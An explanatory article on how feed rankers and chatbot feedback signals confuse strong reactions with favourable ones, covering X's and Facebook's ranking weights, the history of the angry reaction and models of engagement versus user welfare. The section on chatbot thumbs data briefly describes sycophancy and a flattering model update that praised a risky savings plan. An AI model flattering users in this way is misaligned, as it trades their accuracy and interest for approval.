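# Valence-blind reward signals: how learned systems tell good engagement from bad

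## Strength of reaction and direction of reaction

Social media feeds, video recommenders and chatbots learn from how people respond to them. A response has a direction as well as a strength, since people click on, linger over and answer things they hate as well as things they love. Psychologists call the direction *valence*, which is positive for a favourable response and negative for an unfavourable one. *Intensity* is how strong or frequent the response is, regardless of valence. Engineers have to reduce responses to a number, the *reward signal*, which they train or tune the system to increase. A reward signal is *valence-blind* when it rises with the intensity of a response, whether the response is favourable or not.

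404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a case on X, formerly Twitter, in which a user sees a press release from a politician whose party they dislike and writes an angry reply. For each post it might show, X's ranking system estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. An angry reply counts as a reply, so the system raises its estimate that the user will reply to similar posts. This raises those posts' scores, and more press releases of the same kind appear in the user's For You page, the feed that X's algorithm selects. None of these steps requires information about whether the user was angry. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) traced this pattern among 715 American users. Its senior author, Michael Bernstein, complains in Stanford HAI's *Your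 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms treat all engagement, angry or not, as "a kind of desire for more of that kind of content".

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, conceded in a comment that 404 Media added to its article in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that draw replies by making people angry). A month earlier, according to Bier, X had boosted that predictor fifteenfold for posts by friends, and ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. This fix uses friendship as a stand-in, on the reasonable guess that people mostly answer their friends in a friendly way, and still doesn't detect anger.

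### Valence and arousal

Psychologists separated the strength of a reaction from its direction long before online feeds existed. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) argued that emotions fall around a circle with two axes, whereas most psychologists in the 1970s had treated emotions such as sadness, anger and elation as six to twelve independent scales. The horizontal axis is valence, which runs from displeasure to pleasure. The vertical axis runs from sleepiness up to arousal, meaning how activated a person feels. Anticlockwise from pleasure (0°), the circle passes through excitement (45°), arousal (90°), distress (135°), misery (180°), depression, sleepiness and contentment.

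Excitement (45°) and distress (135°) are at the same height on this circle, because the sine of both angles is about 0.71, but their horizontal positions are +0.71 and −0.71. An instrument that measured only height would give the same reading for both. Anger is in the same upper-left quarter as distress.

To test this picture, Russell had 36 students sort 28 emotion words into eight categories and then arrange the categories in a circle; ten of them produced exactly the predicted order. Another 34 students sorted the words into piles by similarity, and a scaling method that did not assume a circle produced nearly the same map from their piles. When raters scored the 28 words separately for pleasure and arousal, the two sets of scores correlated at only .03, so how activated a word sounds is almost unrelated to how pleasant it sounds. The map fits people's actual moods less closely. Among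 343 students who described how they felt that day, the two main dimensions accounted for about 46% of the variation in their answers. Pleasure and arousal correlated at .36, so livelier students also tended to be happier.

Arousal is not quite the same as intensity. On Russell's map, intensity is the strength of a feeling, measured by its distance from the centre, so deep gloom can be very intense and still be low in arousal. A feed records acts, not arousal or intensity, and a person can be deeply moved by a post and scroll on without doing anything the feed records. As in the psychology, though, strength and direction are separate quantities, and measuring one does not give you the other.

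De León and Trilling looked at how Facebook users reacted to front-page Mexican news stories in 2021. An increase of two standard deviations in "angry", "sad", "love" or "wow" reactions went with 10% to 21% more reshares, with the largest increase for "angry". Love and anger therefore went with the same behaviour, though this is a correlation and comes only from news. *Beyond Likes* (2025) raises a similar but more general concern that optimising for engagement can favour content that provokes strong emotion, whether positive or negative.

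### From responses to rewards

*Engagement* means observable behaviour toward an item or a system, such as clicks, replies, watch time, messages sent and return visits. The industry uses the word in nearly the same way. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop of academics and staff from seven large platforms, defines engagement as any action a user takes on an item, though it classes return visits as "retention". Its examples include both "upvote" and "downvote", so engagement by this definition can rise because users dislike more of what they see.

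A company that treats engagement as evidence of what people want relies on *revealed preference*, the wants inferred from people's behaviour. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes feed ranking in these terms. A *stated preference* is what people say they want when asked. The two can differ. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults compared an engagement-maximising feed with feeds they had curated themselves, and one said that the platform "pushes popular stuff that isn't necessarily what I want".

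In a feed, the reward signal is usually a *ranking score*. The system predicts the probability of each possible action on a post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. But companies also maximise measures at higher levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels in all: company-wide goals such as daily active users, six- to twelve-month team goals, the metrics used to decide whether to launch a new feature after a week or two of testing, and the terms of the ranking formula itself. Valence can be lost at any of these levels. Even if a formula penalises posts that people hide, the company may still choose between two such formulas by which produces more impressions.

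Developers commonly tune chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare the chatbot's answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those judgments. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. One known risk is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Instead of collecting ratings, developers can also look for signs of satisfaction in what users do, such as whether they keep a suggested edit or have to repeat a request. Using this *implicit feedback* puts a chatbot developer in much the same position as a feed engineer.

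### What "good" can mean

Even if a system recorded the direction of every response, good or bad, it would still matter what "good" meant. It can mean that the user reacted favourably, for example by pressing "like" or writing back to say thanks. It can also mean that the person felt pleasure at the time, would endorse the experience on reflection, or got a lasting benefit from it.

How people react to something, how it feels to them, and whether it benefits them often differ. An employee clicks "like" on the boss's post and feels nothing. Someone enjoys an evening of videos and wishes the next morning they had gone to bed. A blunt critique of a draft is unpleasant to read and may earn no thanks, but it improves the draft. Flattery gets a good reaction and feels good, but it can serve the person badly.

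Reflective endorsement is different from lasting benefit, since people can sincerely endorse what does them no good. But neither is fully visible when someone clicks, so measuring either one means asking a more searching question or waiting.

Platforms have found these gaps in their own data. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" drew significantly different answers. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that "good for the world" answers were rarer than average, and "bad for the world" answers more common, among the most widely seen posts, especially the top one or two per cent. This shows that a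 post's reach is a poor guide to what people think of it when asked to consider it. It does not show that those posts harmed the people who saw them, because a post can be bad for the world without being bad for the reader.

### A sad post is not a bad response

The missing direction is the valence of a particular reader's response to a post. A classifier trained to tell cheerful text from gloomy text measures the valence of the post's content instead. A friend's account of a parent's last weeks is sad, but readers may be very glad to have read it. Cheerful holiday photographs can leave someone who has just lost a job feeling resentful. Even a reaction button that names an emotion is ambiguous, because a sad face under a death notice usually expresses sympathy, not a wish to see fewer such posts.

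Negative wording is also a weak predictor of what gets shared. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden studied political posts on Facebook and Twitter and found, as Cunningham and colleagues report, that language about the opposing political group had about 4.8 times as strong an effect on sharing as negative emotional language. A filter that demoted posts with negative words would miss much of the language about opposing groups, and it would demote the friend's account of the dying parent.

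### What common signals carry

The signals that platforms and chatbot developers actually collect differ in whether they have a sign at all.

| Signal | What it records | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time, watch time | How long an item held the user's attention | None |
| Click or open | A decision to look, often before the user knows what is there | None |
| Reply, comment, quote | That the user had something to say | None, unless someone analyses the text |
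| Session length, messages sent, return visits | Amount of use | None |
| Like, upvote, thumbs up | Approval at that moment | Positive |
| Hide, "not interested", mute, block, report, thumbs down | Rejection at that moment | Negative |
| Survey answer | A judgment on whatever the question asked | Depends on the question |

Dwell time is the clearest example of a signal that doesn't show whether a reaction is positive or negative. When *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) studied Twitter's notifications, the company was logging whether a user stayed on a post for more than 6, 12 or 20 seconds. A user who stayed out of disgust produced the same entry as one who stayed just as long out of fascination. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the code Twitter published in 2023, approved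 of the apparent absence of dwell time from the formula because people can't help rubbernecking at posts they would never choose to share.

Clicks have a related weakness, because people often click to find out whether they want something. Milli, Belli and Hardt found that Twitter users were more likely to press "See less often" on a notification after opening it than before. They discovered this when a version of their model that left out the link between the two actions gave implausible results. The interface can also change what a signal means. Once Twitter's videos began to play automatically, a video view was presumably weaker evidence that the user had wanted to watch.

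The words of a reply usually show whether the reaction is good or bad, but a system loses that information if it records only that a reply occurred. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists the actions that X's system predicts for each post. "Reply" and "dwell time" are single entries in that list, alongside "not interested", "mute author", "block author" and "report". The last four are clearly negative, and X gives them negative weights. According to Social Media Today, which relays a reporter's reading of the weights X published around September 2026, a reply adds about 5 points and a like 0.5, while "not interested" subtracts 43 and a report 234. X's overall score therefore takes some account of valence, but its reply term is valence-blind and counts for about ten times as much as a like.

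Heavy penalties help only if people use the buttons that trigger them, and mostly they don't. In a 2022 Facebook analysis, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When a reader is annoyed enough to argue but doesn't look for the "not interested" option, the system records a positive signal and no negative one.

Likes do show the direction of a reaction, though imperfectly. Milli, Belli and Hardt point out that people on Twitter also pressed the favourite button to bookmark a post or end a conversation. Even when a like is sincere, it can be unclear what the person liked. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, where someone might have liked the awards, the artist or the dress.

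Thumbs up and thumbs down on a chatbot's answers separate approval from disapproval, as likes and hides do, so thumbs data is not valence-blind in the strict sense. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was therefore not a case of a system that could not tell praise from anger. The problem with thumbs data is that a user can approve of an answer that turns out to be bad for them. For example, a user describes a plan to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, the chatbot calls it brave and well thought out, and the pleased user presses thumbs up. The signal records that reaction correctly, but it will be the same whether the restaurant thrives or closes within the year.

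## What a learner can and cannot infer from unsigned responses

Suppose each item in a feed has a worth $v$ to a given user, positive if the user values it and negative if they would rather not have seen it. The platform can observe whether the user replies, but not $v$ itself. The chance of a reply, $r(v)$, depends on how strongly the user feels. In the simplest case, the curve is symmetric, with $r(v) = r(-v)$, so the user is as likely to reply to a post they hate as to one they love equally strongly.

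Suppose the user sees 1,000 posts of one kind and replies to 50. If $v = +1$, the probability of that record is proportional to $r(1)^{50}(1-r(1))^{950}$. If $v = -1$, $r(-1)$ replaces $r(1)$, but the two are equal, so the probability is the same. A million more posts would allow a precise estimate of the reply rate, and with it the size of $v$, but the ratio between the two probabilities would still be exactly 1. A platform that starts out 90% sure that the user likes such posts, perhaps because they follow the account, will still be 90% sure after seeing the replies.

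Knowing that a user replies more often to posts they love than to posts they hate, or the reverse, helps a learner only if it knows which. A user who loves posts about cycling and replies mostly to what they love leaves the same log as one who hates them and replies mostly to what they hate. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a general version of this argument. It describes a person as a reward function (what the person wants) plus a "planner", the procedure, biases included, that turns wants into actions. Reversing both the wants and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, so a learner couldn't tell the two pairs apart even if it knew what the person would do in every possible situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the original, and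 an absurd explanation, on which the person wants nothing and merely happens to act this way, is simpler than the reasonable one. To get any further, the learner needs what the paper calls a normative assumption, such as "people press 'like' on things they like", which no amount of observed behaviour can supply.

In practice, people often make the assumption when they label the data. *GISTBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models infer people's interests from their viewing histories, classes comments as "explicit positive", together with likes and saves. That is defensible for learning which topics hold someone's interest, but the label is no evidence that the person was glad to see the video. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, models the fully valence-blind case with an "engagement learner" whose payoff is the sum of the absolute values of users' ratings,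 so a rating of −5 adds as much to the payoff as a rating of +5.

### When dislike draws more responses

If the reply curve is symmetric, a ranker that orders posts by predicted replies scores a loved post and an equally hated one the same. If people reply more readily to posts they dislike, the ranker favors disliked posts. For example, suppose 4% of viewers reply to a post worth +1, 6% reply to a post worth −1, and both rates are proportional to the strength of feeling. The post at −1 then ranks above every liked post worth less than +1.5.

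Feedback makes this worse. If the two kinds of post start with equal exposure, and the system then reallocates exposure in proportion to the replies each kind received, the ratio of disliked to liked exposure grows by a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 every round.

| Round | Disliked kind's share of exposure | Overall reply rate | Average worth of a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 5.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 5.2% | −0.20 |
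| 2 | 69% | 5.4% | −0.38 |
| 3 | 77% | 5.5% | −0.54 |
| 4 | 84% | 5.7% | −0.67 |
| 5 | 88% | 5.8% | −0.77 |

The platform's data include the reply rate, which has gone up by 15%, but not the last column. A smaller gap between the reply rates only delays the outcome. With rates of 5% and 5.1%, the disliked kind takes about 102 rounds to reach the same 88%. If you swap the two rates, the liked kind takes over, so the loop amplifies whichever kind gets more replies, whether or not people like it.

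The example gives all users the same tastes and doesn't let them hide posts or quit. It also ignores that users can get tired of arguing, which would lower the 6%, and that people who make posts can notice what gets exposure and produce more of it, which would speed up the shift. Quitting is a limited safeguard because the people who stay are disproportionately those who don't mind the fights, and replies per remaining user can keep rising while the total audience shrinks. The system's own choices also distort its data, since by round five only about one view in eight goes to the kind of post users like. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) modelled a similar loop, in which users know only part of an item's worth to them beforehand and the platform knows none of it.

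*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment with human participants that found a feedback loop driven by approval. Participants tended to click on items they agreed with, and those with more extreme views engaged more actively. A ranking that rewarded engagement therefore moved extreme items up, and less extreme users, who tend to pick whatever is near the top, then interacted with them too. The experiment allowed each participant at most one "highlight" per interaction and, as the paper acknowledges, was less realistic than a field study. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute every such loop to anger, because a vocal minority who love something can have much the same effect.

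### Recovering the sign from several signals

Platforms record more than replies. If signal $j$ has response curve $r_j(v)$ and weight $w_j$, the combined score is

$$S(v) = \sum_j w_j\, r_j(v),$$

and it rises with worth if $\sum_j w_j\, r_j'(v) > 0$ at every value of $v$. Symmetric signals cancel out of the difference $S(v) - S(-v)$, so only signals that respond differently to good and bad can separate a loved post from an equally hated one. The symmetric ones still do damage, though, because on the negative side they rise as posts get worse, and something has to outweigh them.

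Adding likes to a score based on replies corrects only part of the ranking. With the reply rates from the loop, suppose 5% of viewers like a post worth +1 and nobody likes a disliked post. If replies and likes each have a weight of 1, the post at +1 scores 9 and the post at −1 scores 6, so these two are ranked correctly. But a mildly liked post at +0.5 scores only 4.5, which still puts it below the hated post at −1. And no weight on likes can put a mildly disliked post above a hated one, because neither gets any likes.

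Hides can help a learner tell good engagement from bad if they are weighted heavily enough. Suppose 0.2% of viewers hide a post worth −1 and nobody hides a liked post. For the score to rise with worth across the whole range, a hide must then cancel more than 30 replies. Under the weights reported for X, one "not interested" cancels about nine replies, which would be enough only if annoyed users pressed it more often than in this example. The condition also has to hold for each user, but the weights are usually the same for everyone. No weight on hides makes any difference for someone who argues a lot and never hides anything.

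Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, derive the best weights in a model where a platform ranks two items for one user. They define a signal's *value-faithfulness* as the user's expected response to the more valued item minus the expected response to the less valued one. Replies in the loop example have a value-faithfulness of 4 − 6 = −2 percentage points. When the value is negative, the paper recommends reversing the signal, so *not* replying would count as the good sign. The optimal weight is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the platform's prediction. A signal with four times the value-faithfulness of clicks and eight times the prediction variance should therefore get half the weight of clicks.

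They tried this on data covering about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They assumed that a "love" reaction marked one unit of value, and valued every other reaction by its correlation with "love". Their weights produced more value by that measure than Facebook's own weights did, and the top-ranked links also contained less misinformation, although the formula wasn't designed to reduce it. The measure of value is weak because a widely seen link is likely to collect more of every reaction, so even "angry" can correlate with "love" for reasons unrelated to whether anyone values the link.

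### Anchoring on one trusted signal

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, the study of Twitter notifications by Milli, Belli and Hardt, aims to learn from data how each signal relates to value, so that nobody has to choose weights by hand. It treats value as a hidden yes-or-no variable $V$ and tries to estimate $P(V=1 \mid \text{behaviours})$, the probability that the user valued an item given everything they did with it. The designer supplies a diagram of which behaviours depend on which, and one *anchor*, a behaviour $A$ whose relation to value the designer assumes. On Twitter the anchor was the "See less often" button, on the assumption that nobody ever pressed it on a notification they valued.

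For any pattern of other behaviours $b$, the platform can count how often users showed that pattern and pressed the button:

$$P(A{=}1, b) = P(b, V{=}1)\,P(A{=}1 \mid b, V{=}1) + P(b, V{=}0)\,P(A{=}1 \mid b, V{=}0).$$

A matching equation covers users who showed the pattern but did not press. If the press rates on the right are known, the two equations have two unknowns, and the solution is unique as long as users press at different rates on valued and unvalued items. As a simplified example, suppose users press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none that they do. If they press it on 0.5% of the notifications they reply to, then they didn't value a quarter of the notifications they replied to.

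Nobody observes that 2%, so Milli, Belli and Hardt add two assumptions about the anchor to get the press rates. The first is that no other recorded behaviour depends on it, which is reasonable for a button people usually press last. The second is that once someone has pressed it, the actions that led to the press, such as opening the notification, carry no further information about value. They also compare notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this step heuristic and warn that it can mislead. If the algorithm had been trained to get clicks, people would click more on its choices whether or not they valued them more.

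The model was fitted to three days of data from millions of users. It estimated a 65% probability of value for a click, 77% for watching a video and 84% for following a link. It also captured combinations of behaviours that fixed weights could not express. A long stay in the app after opening a notification from the phone's home screen implied a 91% chance of value, compared with 64% when the user was already in the app and clicked from the notifications tab. A cruder version, which assumed that all behaviours were independent given value, estimated nearly every probability at or below zero.

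Replies came out at 93%. The paper opens by noting that a user may reply out of anger, yet its model ranks replying well above clicking as evidence of value. That may be right for notifications, which often concern people the user knows. But the diagram has no arrow between replying and "See less often", so the model assumes that annoyed people who reply are as likely to press the button as equally annoyed people who open the notification but don't reply. If people vent in a reply instead of pressing the button, they look satisfied. Comparing the estimates with survey responses would test this, and the paper recommends such comparisons but doesn't report one.

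### Users who respond to what they don't want

Even a perfect detector of anger would miss the problem that *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models. The platform in the model cares only about users' welfare, so the results don't depend on advertising, but it can measure only how long people stay. It is like a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes the empty bowl as a request for more will refill it, though the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be fine.

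In the model, a user scrolls through items one at a time, and two decision-makers share control. *System 2* looks ahead, and its preferences represent what the user really wants. *System 1* is impulsive. While system 2 is still interested, each item gives it an average value $\bar v$, and after each item it remains interested with probability $q$, the content's *span*. The same time spent elsewhere would be worth $W$ per item. Each item triggers system 1 with probability $p$, the content's *moreishness*, and the user then goes straight on to the next item without deciding to.

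A session therefore has two phases. While interest lasts, the user sees $1/(1-q)$ items on average, with a net gain of $\bar v - W$ on each. After that they have had enough, but they stay until an item fails to hook them, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items at a cost of $W$ each. Expected utility $S$ and expected session length $T$ are

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

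If the first expression is negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

When $\bar v = 3$ and $W = 1$, a feed with a span of 0.75 and a moreishness of 0.5 gives users a utility of 7 per session, while a feed with a span of 0.5 and a moreishness of 0.75 gives them 1. Sessions on both feeds last five items on average, and the whole distribution of session lengths is identical, because $T$ is the sum of two random waiting times and swapping them does not change the sum. No amount of session-length data can therefore distinguish the two feeds, for much the same reason that a learner could not tell $v$ from $-v$ using replies.

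Suppose the span stays at 0.5 while the platform experiments with more moreish content. As $p$ rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8, the average session grows from 2 items to 3, 5 and 6, and the user's utility falls from 4 to 3, 1 and 0. Past 0.8 the user quits, so a platform that maximises session length will choose $p = 0.8$, where the user gets no utility. If the platform keeps raising $p$, it sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

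Moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping content may also be better. If value per item rises with moreishness, say as $\bar v = 3 + 2p$, utility climbs from 4 to a peak of 5 at $p = 0.5$, then declines, reaching zero at about 0.88. Higher engagement indicates higher utility only up to that peak. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content available is strictly worse for the user than the best content available, it must be more moreish, or have a longer span with less value per item, or both. A long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done is an example of the second fault, which can occur even when the user isn't impulsive.

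Session lengths alone can't show which case a platform is in, but longer sessions combined with fewer people visiting suggest moreish content. If many users leave immediately after a "take a break" prompt, that also suggests moreish content, because the prompt gives system 2 a chance to decide. These inferences assume that users can estimate what a visit will be worth to them and stay away when it isn't worth it. The model also leaves out habit formation, which would probably make matters worse.

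*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta's research lab, tries to infer utility from return visits. In its model, every session raises the chance that the user comes back, through a fast-fading effect attributed to impulse and a slow-fading one attributed to utility. Agarwal and colleagues prove that under mild conditions visit times are enough to tell the two effects apart. On synthetic data, recommending for the slow effect served users much better than recommending for engagement. But the proof only separates a fast effect from a slow one, and calling the slow one "utility" is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. That assumption fails for anyone who keeps coming back for months to something they wish they could give up. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction.

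### The case for engagement

On salad-like content, engagement works well. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if moreishness never exceeds $\alpha$ and every item's average value lies within $\beta$ of some $v_0$, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

$$2\beta\,E[T^*] + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $T^*$ is the session length under the content that is best for the user. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.1$, $v_0 = 3$ and sessions of two items, that comes to less than 0.6 out of a utility of about 4. A specialist forum or a recipe site might plausibly qualify. A general feed that mixes friends' news with celebrity gossip and political fights probably doesn't, because its items differ too much in value.

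People also seem to prefer engagement-ranked feeds to unranked ones, at least in that they use them more. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Time spent is itself an unsigned signal, so these figures could reflect how hard ranked feeds are to stop scrolling. The rate of return visits is better evidence, because opening an app is more of a decision than continuing to scroll. Several platforms told the workshop that this rate was also substantially lower without ranking. However, the ranked feeds in these tests used quality terms as well as predicted engagement, so the differences cannot be attributed to predicted engagement alone.

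Tom Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait and scams, from what he calls sensitive content, such as nudity, bad language and partisan speech. Engagement ranking often amplifies both, but low-quality content drives users away in the long run, while sensitive content tends to keep them. Platforms that asked users about sensitive content were often disappointed to get fairly positive answers. So a post that embarrasses the company or worries its critics may still have a positive $v$ for the person reading it.

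Longer tests sometimes show when engagement is misleading. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. A company that decides on launches after a week or two of testing would have got both wrong. Planning for the long term need not sacrifice much engagement. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a choice between popular and niche items in which maximising engagement can greatly reduce users' utility, while a policy that plans ahead comes close to the best achievable engagement and utility.

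The other argument for engagement is practical. Every visit produces engagement data at no extra cost, and Agarwal and colleagues note that models can predict engagement with high accuracy. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data. This matters because, under Milli, Pierson and Garg's weighting rule, even a faithful signal deserves little weight if the platform can barely predict it. In an essay introduced by CHAI's *What's Right and What's Wrong with Optimizing for Engagement* (2022), Jonathan Stray, Priyanjana Bengani and Luke Thorburn accept that engagement has known harms but expect platforms to keep optimising for it. Replacements for engagement also tend to rely on it. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts users' answers to a survey about their interests, and its inputs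 include the main ranking model's existing predictions.

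## How feed rankers turn clicks, replies and angry faces into one score

A real ranking score has the same form as the sum $S(v)$ in the model above, but it uses predictions for each viewer and post instead of the response curves. Outsiders know two such scores, Facebook's and X's, in unusual detail because former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents in 2021 and X has published its weights.

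### From a few thousand posts to one list

When someone opens X, the system first gathers candidate posts. One component, Thunder, holds recent posts from the accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform for posts that resemble what the user has engaged with. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code X released in August 2026, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts by people the user has blocked. Facebook starts similarly, with what Meta's *Ranking and content* calls an "inventory" of new posts from the user's friends, Pages and groups.

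Next, a model predicts what this particular viewer would do with each candidate. In the code that X released in January 2026, codepointer, in *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, found 18 probabilities, from liking to reporting, and a predicted viewing time. JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the August version. The ranking score is the weighted sum of these predictions:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a w_a\,\hat p_a(u,i),$$

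where $\hat p_a(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that viewer $u$ takes action $a$ on post $i$, and $w_a$ is the weight of that action. A few terms use a predicted quantity, such as seconds of viewing, in place of a probability, and some platforms add a predicted survey answer.

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights. Either factor can fail to distinguish positive responses from negative ones. X predicts only whether a viewer will reply, so no weight can separate friendly replies from furious ones. Facebook's data did distinguish an angry face from a loving one, but the company gave both the same positive weight, a problem it could fix by changing one of the weights.

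X then adjusts the summed scores. A post whose negative terms outweigh its positive ones goes into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and later ones never less than 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75%. The system may also move one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, and it accepts some loss of score to make neighbouring posts less alike. It then selects 50 posts, runs safety checks and shows 35. Of these adjustments, only the band for net-negative posts depends on whether the viewer would respond favourably.

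### Why an angry face was worth five likes

In late 2017, Facebook users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. In response, the company developed a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in just over a month and launched it in early 2018. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, CNN Business) reports the starting values from internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people interacting were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

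A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or symbols. "You should be ashamed of yourself" passed that test, so it earned as many points as thirty likes from the same person. It earned 9 points even when a stranger wrote it.

To set these numbers, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. It also analysed experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, to estimate how much more people would post as a result. Both studies concerned the people who exchange feedback. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the document mentions no survey about the content of the posts or comments. The 30 points therefore reflect what a typical comment means to the people involved and how well it keeps them posting, not whether a given comment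 is kind or whether the person reading the post was glad to see the post.

The fivefold weight on reactions predated MSI. In 2017, about a year after adding "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" to the like button, Facebook began counting each of them as five likes in its ranking. According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation, the company reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and showed that the post had made a greater emotional impression. Both reasons concern the intensity of a reaction, so they apply equally to "angry" and "love", and Facebook gave the two the same weight.

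Facebook also had a commercial reason, since it tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. Live video could have a weight as high as 600, until the company capped it at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Weights like these are weak evidence of what viewers value, because the company used them to change what people did.

Staff saw the problem with reactions early. In a message that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces, one employee asked whether the new weight would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". Merrill and Oremus quote another warning that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, to which a colleague replied, "It's possible." Mark Zuckerberg had publicly encouraged people to use the angry face to show that they disliked something. People who followed this advice caused Facebook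 to show more of the kind of post they disliked.

### How the weight fell to zero

By November 2018, a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" was circulating inside Facebook. It reported that the more negative comments a post linking to BuzzFeed drew, the more clicks the link got, and that the pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. Major bad news would produce this correlation even if the ranking had no effect. But the memo focused on incentives, because a publisher who noticed the pattern could profit from it.

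According to an internal note from April 2019 that Metz describes, several European political parties complained that engagement on their positive and policy posts had collapsed after the 2018 change, and said they had turned to attacks in response. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. The figure is the party's own, and a party has reason to blame Facebook for its tone. But the complaint describes a harm that a short test of new weights on viewers alone would miss, because such a test holds the supply of posts roughly fixed.

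In 2018 Facebook lowered the weight of emoji reactions from five likes to four, but still weighted them all equally. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. That April the company introduced a mechanism to demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, so an angry face could now add points in one part of the system and count against the post in another. The documents don't show where the mechanism applied.

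Demotion also didn't work on the highest-scoring posts. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged bad, but it had set no upper limit on scores. An average post scored a few hundred points, while a few scored as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

A proposal in late 2019 would have given "love" and "sad" four points because they seemed safer, and reduced the others, but the company dropped it at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that caution had won out "by not trying to distinguish different reaction types and hence different emotions". Employees made a serious case for that caution, pointing out that anger is a core human emotion and that posts which provoke it may be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. Someone who presses "angry" under a report of police corruption is probably angry at the police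 and may be grateful for the report. Other reactions are just as hard to interpret. People in Myanmar, for example, took "haha" as an insult when it appeared under a serious post.

Facebook finally changed how it weighted reactions in 2020 because of research showing that users consistently disliked getting angry faces on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. It first cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes. In September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Metz found that staff had also considered 0.5 for "angry" and had asked the communications department which number would be more "externally defendable".

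Afterwards, Merrill and Oremus report, the company's data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their level of activity didn't change. Other changes in the same revision, which also stopped counting single-character comments, may explain some of this. The findings describe the posts people saw but don't measure whether people were happier to see them.

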